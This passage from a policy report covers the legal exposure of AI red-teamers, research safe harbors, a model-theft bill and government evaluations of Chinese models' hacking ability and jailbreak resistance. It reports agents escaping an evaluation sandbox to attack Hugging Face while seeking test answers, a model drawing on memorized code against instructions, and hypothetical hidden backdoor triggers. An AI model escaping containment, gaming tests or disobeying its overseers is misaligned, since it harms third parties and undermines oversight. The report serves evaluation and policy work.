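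The committees that receive notices under the House bill could count the approvals themselves. They could not calculate an approval rate, because the bill would require agency heads to notify them only when approving an exception.

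## Who is liable when research breaks a rule or causes harm

Permission to use a restricted model does not prevent a developer from suing a laboratory, a prosecutor from charging one of its staff or an outsider from claiming compensation. A Pentagon waiver, for example, lifts only one ban under one statute, so a researcher with a waiver can still break a contract or commit a crime. The laboratory's logs can become evidence in any of these cases.

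### Five legal risks

These are the main risks under US law.

| Risk | What triggers it | Who can act | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a provider's terms | Doing something the terms forbid, such as jailbreaking | The provider | The provider's permission |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Using a computer without authorization, or beyond it | Federal prosecutors; anyone who suffers a loss | Authorization from the computer's owner |
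| Section 1201 of the copyright law | Getting around a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Anyone injured; prosecutors, if the act was willful and for profit | Exemption for good-faith security research |
| Export controls | Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person without a license | The Commerce Department; prosecutors, if the act was willful | A license; exclusions for published technology and fundamental research |
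| Criminal law on outputs | Making or possessing illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images | Prosecutors | Very narrow |

The rules researchers are most likely to break are a provider's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including jailbreaking. The companies wrote these terms to deter misuse, but did not clearly say when red-teaming was acceptable. A provider that sued for damages would have to prove a loss, and a few thousand adversarial prompts rarely cause one. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users in unusually blunt terms that if they knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You".

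The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more frightening because it carries prison sentences. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. A researcher who jailbreaks a model through her own account therefore has a decent defense, although it is unclear how the ruling applies when she uses prompts to get past a filter. Her defense is much weaker if the provider closes her account and she opens another under a different name. Companies have already argued that testing is hacking. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI alleged this about the *New York Times*' research into its models when it sought to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit.

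In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge "good-faith security research" under the Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. The policy helps researchers, but a company can still sue, state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and a later administration could withdraw it. Because it is limited to security flaws, it clearly covers a red-teamer who gets a model to leak other users' data, but probably not a political scientist who jailbreaks the model to study bias.

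### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act became a concern because AI companies put technical controls around their software, which is copyrighted. Researchers asked for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, including studies of biased, sexually explicit or infringing outputs, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the request.

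The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption on October 28, 2024. Shira Perlmutter, then head of the Copyright Office, had advised that researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from section 1201. She also advised that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the petitioners lacked enough evidence that section 1201 deterred testing.

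When the Copyright Office refused the exemption, it also stated that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 (Alger, 2024, *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*). Researchers who use those techniques therefore need no exemption. Anyone who breaks encryption for a purpose other than security still risks liability, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. If a phone maker ships a small model with encrypted weights, a researcher who decrypts them to look for a vulnerability may fall under the existing security exemption, but one who decrypts them to measure the model's racial bias probably does not. The office considers new exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

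### Risks that a developer cannot waive

A developer's promise not to sue doesn't prevent the government from taking action. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Commerce Department does not have to prove intent in a civil case, so a professor who mistakenly believed that her student had a green card could still face a penalty. Her university would usually do better to report the mistake than to wait for the department to find it, because voluntary disclosure reduces the penalty.

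Criminal law on what models produce is stricter still. US federal law has a defense for a person who possessed fewer than three child sexual abuse images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This could protect a tester who came across one image by accident, but not a team that set out to measure how often a model produces them. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments write safe harbors for such testing, and acknowledged that only a statute might guarantee protection from prosecution. Britain's scheme for authorized testers would provide such protection once ministers write the regulations.

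### Protection from lawsuits and protection of accounts

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments, which they called a legal and a technical safe harbor.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue anyone doing good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any of its terms that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she acted in good faith. In return, she would have to test only the systems the rules cover, report flaws promptly, avoid damaging systems or invading anyone's privacy, and normally keep dangerous details confidential for about 90 days.

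The technical safe harbor concerns the researcher's account. A developer can end a project by closing the account, without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. An artist who found that Midjourney's system reproduced copyrighted images lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars and was difficult because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

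The proposal offers two ways to protect researchers' accounts. The first is advance review by a university, nonprofit or government body, which would give approved researchers their own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse of the keys. The University of Michigan had played a similar role for researchers using Meta's social media data. The second is an independent appeal after a suspension, which would restore the account if the research turned out to have been legitimate.

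In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic each reserved the right to decide what counted as good-faith research. A promise not to punish such research gives researchers little protection if the company can decide, after reading an embarrassing paper, that the work was not in good faith.

Longpre and a larger group followed up in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focuses on what happens after someone finds a flaw. It calls for a standard report form and rules of engagement, disclosure programs that accept many types of flaw and include a legal safe harbor, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it affects. Sharing is especially important for AI because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who notifies only OpenAI may leave Anthropic and Google exposed, but if she contacts all three, she needs legal protection from all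 three. The standard form could help her too, since a dated report with steps to reproduce the flaw is good evidence of her intent.

### Safe harbors since 2024

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by adding "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor, but the scope remained ambiguous. Progress was slow elsewhere, and *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

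Many technology companies have safe harbors written for ordinary security research. IBM's policy (2025) covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability". GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over good-faith violations of its bug-bounty rules, and allows a limited exemption from its site policies. It recognizes that it can't bind other companies, so if a report affects one of them, GitHub passes on the substance only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher.

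In January 2026 HackerOne, the bug-reporting platform, tried to extend this approach by announcing a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that companies can adopt to authorize testing of their AI systems (HackerOne (2026)). According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety and unintended behavior as well as conventional security, so it fills the main gap in the Justice Department's policy. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explains that a clear statement may help distinguish a test from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. But the framework is voluntary and protects researchers only if a company adopts it. Signatories to the EU's code of practice have gone further by promising not to sue evaluators who meet their criteria or close their accounts.

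### Whether these protections reach restricted models

A permission binds only the party that gave it. If the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver to test DeepSeek, the analyst may use the model on a Pentagon system, but DeepSeek can still close her account if she uses the API and breaks its terms. If DeepSeek invited a Pentagon contractor to red-team its model, the contractor would still need a waiver to do that work under a Pentagon contract. In June, Anthropic's partners had the company's permission to use Mythos 5, but that did not protect them from the Commerce Department's order.

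A safe harbor also does not give anyone a right to use a withheld model. A promise to tolerate jailbreaks of Fable protects people who have a Fable account. It would not protect someone who reached Mythos through a vendor's systems without permission, even if they only ran a benchmark and reported the results. They would have accessed a computer without authorization, and their intentions would matter mainly to a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges.

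Downloaded weights avoid most of these problems. A researcher running DeepSeek on her own server has no account to lose and needs nobody's authorization to use the computer. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that much independent red-teaming used Meta's Llama models for this reason. The weights come with a license, which sometimes lets the developer end the user's rights, but the developer cannot switch off a copy. An American academic whose work falls outside the bans may therefore run less legal risk with a distrusted Chinese model than with a withheld American one. If safe harbors remain weak, this difference in risk will tend to draw independent testers away from the most capable models.

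### California's suit against OpenAI

A test can also injure someone who had no part in it, and neither a waiver nor a safe harbor removes that person's right to sue.

The leading case began in July 2026, when about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

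California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

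OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed out that it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has some grounds to complain of unfair treatment, but other companies' failures do not make a test safe. The published reports should help its case more, especially if courts want developers to investigate incidents openly. However, Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding detailed information about the other incidents from his investigators.

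The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about interference with rights that a community shares. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to award restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a misleading safety claim once for each of a million customers, again against each defendant, they would be $5 billion.

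None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim for damages. It chose not to sue (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). In September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group is asking the court to prevent further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

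### Who would pay after an outside researcher's test

California's allegations imply that a careful tester contains the agents, watches them during the run, acts on early warnings and tells those affected, though no court has to accept its theory. UK AISI fell short on some of these measures in its own July incident, but it found no evidence of real-world harm, so any claim for damages would have been small.

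If a university's agent caused serious damage, the victim would probably sue the university for negligence, because employers are generally liable for their employees' work. An independent researcher would have to pay damages herself or through insurance. Neither could expect much help from the model's developer, because open-weight licenses usually disclaim all liability and OpenAI's terms for biology access generally make customers cover third-party claims when their use broke the terms. Suing a federal tester such as CAISI is harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows suits over government employees' negligence but excludes policy judgments, and CAISI might argue that allowing internet access during a test was such a judgment.

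Victims have a harder time recovering damages when a finding leaks than when an agent escapes. Suppose a thief steals a working exploit from a laboratory and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that the laboratory owed it a duty of care and could have foreseen the crime. Many American courts also resist negligence claims for purely financial losses. The hospital would probably bear most of the cost, although the laboratory might owe the developer damages if the leak broke a confidentiality agreement.

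California argues in its complaint that the public should not have to pay for protection from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That is plainly right for OpenAI, which can afford better containment and the damages when containment fails. But applying the same principle without limit to a group of four academics would stop them from testing agents at all. Requiring insurance for tests of dangerous agents would be a reasonable compromise. Insurers would ask about the sandbox before covering a test, and a victim would have someone to collect from.

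### Evaluators and the model theft bill

Laws meant for companies that copy models could also apply to evaluators. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in April. A committee approved it 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, and in June Huizenga offered it as an amendment to a larger House measure. It does not appear to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage on November 15 in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

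The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as querying a closed model to extract its capabilities without authorization in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The person querying the model must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorized credentials, or break terms that prohibit using the model's outputs for these purposes. The government would publish a list of foreign attackers and could put them on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or freeze their American assets.

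A foreign laboratory that only measures a model is outside this definition because it is not building another model, but this is hard to prove. The bill allows officials to infer the purpose from the volume, structure and timing of queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, and the use of several accounts together. An evaluation of hacking ability can show several of these signs, since it consists of many structured queries about one capability, often sent within days of a model's release.

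Token volume is a particularly poor way to tell distillation from evaluation now that evaluators test agents. The six Chinese companies accused of distillation extracted billions of tokens over about two years, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI budgeted a billion tokens for just ten attempts when testing Kimi K3 on one simulated network. Much of an agent's total is repeated input, which is useless for distillation, but a crude monitor might not exclude it.

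Some safety research meets the definition. A Canadian team might jailbreak Claude, collect its deceptive answers and train a small model to detect similar ones. The team would be using one model's outputs to develop another, and its good intentions would not matter if it broke the relevant terms. The bill excludes model training that follows the terms or that the owner has approved, but it has no exemption for evaluation, academic research or security testing. Its exception for national security work covers only activities of the United States.

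The definition also creates a problem for testers who hide their identity. An evaluator may reasonably want to use an ordinary account under another name to check that the developer does not give known testers a better-behaved model. This would look to the developer like using "misrepresented" credentials.

The bill's sanctions apply to foreign persons, so they mostly do not affect American laboratories. But the bill does not define "United States person", so it is unclear whether a foreign student at an American university could be sanctioned. The government is unlikely to sanction a respected British institute over a benchmark. A more realistic risk is that developers would report unusual traffic to the Commerce Department through the bill's information-sharing system, close the accounts, and leave a small foreign group to prove its innocence.

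Maldonado (2026, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*) supports the bill but wants explicit safe harbors for academic research and legitimate security testing. She also objects that it relies heavily on companies' terms of service, which differ between providers and change often. She would instead target account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That change would protect the Canadian team if it used its own name, but the anonymous tester might still have trouble. Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) describes a second bipartisan bill, which would have NIST develop federal guidance on countering distillation. That guidance could usefully explain how evaluation traffic differs from copying.

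### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Broader immunity for researchers makes it more useful to pose as one. A criminal caught getting an exploit from Claude has an incentive to say he was red-teaming it, and companies that distill models could make the same claim. The agencies' advisory describes Chinese developers avoiding detection by using proxies and third-party services that obscure users' details, and inventing a research institute would not be much harder.

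Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor should depend on what people do rather than who they claim to be. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. Someone who sold an exploit or never reported it would not qualify, and anything already criminal would remain so. They also point out that the present rules deter honest researchers but not attackers, who ignore them.

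Judging researchers' conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits. Anonymous or overseas attackers have little fear of being sued, so a developer that gives up its right to sue good-faith researchers loses very little protection. Waiting to judge conduct works less well for account closures, because closing an account can stop an attack in progress. It also works badly when the model's answer is itself dangerous. A person who obtains instructions for growing a pathogen could file a complete disclosure report and still have the instructions.

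Developers should therefore offer the legal safe harbor widely and be more selective about which accounts they leave open. For most subjects, such as bias, copyright or political censorship, a prompt appeal to someone outside the company would be enough. For biological weapons and the most serious hacking, checking people first is reasonable. Universities could do some of that checking, but if they are responsible for every misuse of their keys, they may approve only the least risky projects. Universities also couldn't help people like the artist who tested Midjourney unless they agreed to sponsor outsiders.

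## What evaluators have learned about foreign models

Testers of Chinese models avoid most of these legal risks because the developers usually publish the weights. CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them with UK AISI.

| Published | Model | What the testers measured | Main result on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks of ability, security and censorship, plus cost | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark |
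| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight ability benchmarks; censorship in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine ability benchmarks; cost | About eight months behind |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine ability benchmarks; hijacking; hacking and biology safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | ExploitBench and one simulated network | Above GLM-5.2, far below the best US models |
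| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | The best open-weight model at hacking so far |

### From DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

In the first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

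Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the strongest Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found its performance uneven. It scored 93.1% on one set of contest mathematics, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored 40.0%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, but below gpt-oss at 49.5% and well below GPT-5 at 73.5%.

CAISI also measured how often the model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. The rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who asked only in English would have thought the model largely uncensored. CAISI's later assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not include a censorship test, so they do not show whether newer models behave the same way.

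By the time it released V4 Pro, DeepSeek had become competitive on price. In 2025, CAISI found that a comparable American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's. In 2026, it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

V4 Pro did best on familiar kinds of tests. It scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 91% for Opus 4.6 and 96% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

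GLM-5.2 was much harder to manipulate than the DeepSeek models of 2025. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, choosing the best for each situation, and none succeeded. CAISI's automated red-teaming system found attacks that worked, but needed more attempts than with other open-weight models and fewer than with American ones. Public jailbreaks often made the model's answers to malicious requests less detailed. The improvement since 2025 looks large, but is hard to measure exactly because the 2025 and 2026 tests may not have used the same attacks.

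GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI graded these answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy, so the results don't distinguish useful answers from confident mistakes. Biologists would have to check the answers to find out, and their notes would be dangerous to publish.

### How the testers measured Kimi K3's hacking ability

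The first of Kimi K3's two tests was ExploitBench. For each of the 41 browser flaws, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and can capture up to 16 flags. It earns the easiest flags by reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Harder ones require reading and writing memory at will, then taking control of what the program does next. The hardest requires arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program they like.

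CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures. There are 656 flags, 16 for each of 41 flaws, so Kimi K3's 32% is equivalent to about 210 flags. However, UK AISI and CAISI found that it never achieved arbitrary code execution. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and scored 76.2% overall, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

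K3's percentage score was a little under half that of the leaders. The gap was much wider for a criminal who needs a finished attack, because a crash or a partial foothold in memory is of little use until somebody completes the attack. A skilled human could complete some of these partial attacks, though, so K3 isn't harmless even though it scored zero on the last step.

The second test, The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven. The one success shows that K3 can complete such an attack, but one in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to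 about 45%. The network has no defenders, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the agent.

The Decoder suggests that K3 might do well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits because of its training data. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of exploit development. This explanation is plausible, but a developer can also train a model directly on hacking tasks. Axios reported that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, letting it practice in controlled environments.

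### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

CAISI's July 8 report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. In the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, the same model scored 24%, or 24.4% by The Decoder's reading of the chart. Neither report explains the difference of about 20 flags.

The three-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI gives an uncertainty of 0.9 points on the first score, apparently a standard error. If the second score has a similar error, the gap is more than twice what random variation would typically produce.

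A change in the test is more likely. CAISI may have switched from averaging a model's attempts to counting its best one. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, noted that CAISI's later score for GLM-5.3 took the best of three attempts at each task, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Counting the best attempt can greatly raise a score. A model with a one-in-three chance of capturing each flag on any attempt would average 33% on single attempts but about 70% on the best of three.

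The settings may also have changed. The Japanese institute gave GLM-5.2 one attempt at each task and scored it at 17.5%. After adjusting how its software handled the model's reasoning, it scored the same model at 21.0%. That shift is slightly larger than the one between CAISI's two reports.

Until CAISI explains the difference, models can be reliably compared only within one report. K3 led GLM-5.2 by eight points when the same testers ran both for one assessment. Comparing K3's 32% with GLM-5.2's older score of 21.4% would exaggerate that lead by about a third.

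### Eight months or four to seven?

CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by eight months covers hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, with equal weight for each. CAISI uses item response theory, a method developed for grading human exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

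p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a point scale and looks for the date when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

Each additional 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That assumption fits V4 Pro only roughly, because the model was close to the best American models in mathematics but far behind them on PortBench. The estimated lag would be shorter with more weight on mathematics and longer with more weight on private software tests.

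UK AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones covers only hacking and uses a simpler method. The institute finds a closed model with results similar to an open-weight model's and counts the months between the two releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on simulated networks and on 70 narrow tasks, such as cryptography and reverse engineering, with five attempts at each task.

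| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | About eight months | About six months |
| CAISI, hacking | No separate estimate | About four months |
| UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Five months | Four months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | More than seven months | Just under seven months |

The two institutes largely agree when they measure the same thing. Both found GLM-5.2's skill on bounded hacking tasks similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Chinese models lagged further on the simulated network, where an agent has to sustain a plan over many steps. V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even at its release. The headline range of four to seven months therefore understates V4 Pro's lag on long attacks. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because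 it has fewer networks than narrow tasks, and because poor planning, as well as poor hacking, may cause an agent to stall.

The gap has narrowed. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

A model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if the leading models have just improved sharply. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on hacking, but in June 2026 it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which was announced only two months before it. UK AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match that jump.

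GLM-5.3 came close to doing so in August. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's institute measured 52.1%, and CAISI's best-of-three score was about 61%. The set-ups differ, but all three scores are near that of Mythos Preview, which was four months older. The leading American models had improved by then, and Z.ai's own comparison put Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

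These estimates matter most to defenders, because the lead is the time they have to fix the flaws a withheld model finds before criminals can download a similar one. A hospital that takes a year to patch its systems benefits little from a four-month lead.

### A score of 0.61 that became 8.34

Estimates like these may be too low because testers may not get the best performance out of an open-weight model. UK AISI concedes that it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to each one. A criminal group could spend weeks building tools for a single model and would not be limited to 300 messages.

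The Japanese institute's test of GLM-5.3 suggests that the error can be large. The model averaged 0.61 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, each scored from 0 to 16, while its predecessor had averaged 2.80. Staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades an exploit, so it got no credit for any exploit it might have written.

The institute then changed three settings at once:

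- whether to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn
- whether to keep the reasoning it received in the working context
- whether to request the model's reasoning mode explicitly

GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, according to 日本時事新聞. It reached the top level on eight tasks, seven of them with arbitrary code execution. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that level once, and GLM-5.2 never did. The run cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. The institute could not say which of the three settings caused the increase.

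The institute caught the mistake because the first score was implausibly low. If the faulty settings had cut the score by only a third, the result would have looked ordinary and the institute would have had less reason to check. Evaluators could detect such an error by trying to reproduce one of the developer's scores on an agent benchmark. CAISI's short-answer checks on GLM-5.2 might miss it.

Findings also go out of date quickly. On October 2 the Japanese institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. The institute reached a different conclusion in its second report four weeks later.

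### Government and independent testers

Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, agrees with the governments about which Chinese models are best at hacking. It tests models on CyScenarioBench, a private set of attacks with several dependent stages. GLM-5.2 never completed a scenario. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 then completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

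That agreement is useful because Irregular wrote its own tests and ran K3 on its own servers, while the two institutes had only limited access to the model before its weights were released. Irregular also found that K3 produced no verified result on FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find new flaws in real software. This is consistent with K3's failure to complete an exploit on ExploitBench.

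Irregular's account of K3 is harder to check, however, because it omits how many scenarios the model completed, how many attempts it had and how uncertain the result is. CAISI's published record is much fuller. An outside firm without CAISI's access to unfiltered American models may also record an American model's refusal as a lack of skill, making a Chinese model look better by comparison.

Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs it reviewed, the model had drawn on code memorized in training, which scores alone would not show. Memorized code makes it possible to spot an inserted flaw by comparison, without understanding why the flaw is dangerous. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular forbade it. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is in the model's weights.

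ExploitBench has the same weakness, since it uses public flaws whose fixes and analyses a model may have seen. This is a good reason to give more weight to private tests such as PortBench, though the weakness doesn't necessarily favor Chinese models, because Irregular saw the same behavior in closed ones. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points, 75.3% to 81.0%. On PortBench it trailed by about 36, 41.7% to 78.0%. The tests also differ in difficulty, so familiarity probably explains only part of the wider gap on PortBench.

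Other independent tests have rated Chinese models more highly. The companies Semgrep and Graphistry found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities and investigating incidents, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This does not contradict CAISI's findings, because CAISI mainly measured exploitation. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 show the same difference between finding flaws and exploiting them. The model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%), but completed only 130 attack-building tasks on another benchmark, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. An official worried about attacks and a company looking for help with defense could reasonably judge the same model differently.

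Competitors test these models too. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this result, and it compared a model without external filters to one with them. The comparison is still realistic, because a criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 gets it without filters.

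### What the tests cannot show

Benchmarks are poorly suited to finding hidden triggers, so a good score does not rule one out. Suppose somebody trained a model to write insecure code only when a request mentions a particular defense contractor. The model could score normally on every test that CAISI has published, since none would contain the name. If the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests, a test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one insecure answer would look like a routine error. This example is not evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai has built such a trigger.

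Evaluators need different methods to search for triggers, such as varying the names, dates and languages in otherwise identical requests, or examining the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. They can learn a lot from varying requests when they know what to vary, as K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese show.

CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 also apply to the downloaded models, so a company cannot use them to learn how either developer's own service filters requests or handles customers' data.

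CAISI also did not test versions with the trained refusals removed. This probably matters little for hacking, because neither GLM-5.2 nor K3 refused to build exploits when the request did not sound malicious. It matters more in biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions. It is unknown how much dangerous knowledge the model would reveal without those refusals, and anyone with the weights and some skill could remove them and find out.

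CAISI should add a version of the model with its safeguards removed to its biology tests and report only the overall result. This would require creating a more dangerous model, so CAISI should keep that copy on an isolated machine and delete it afterwards. But offenders can make their own copy from the same public files, and officials currently have to guess what it could do.

### The House committees' report

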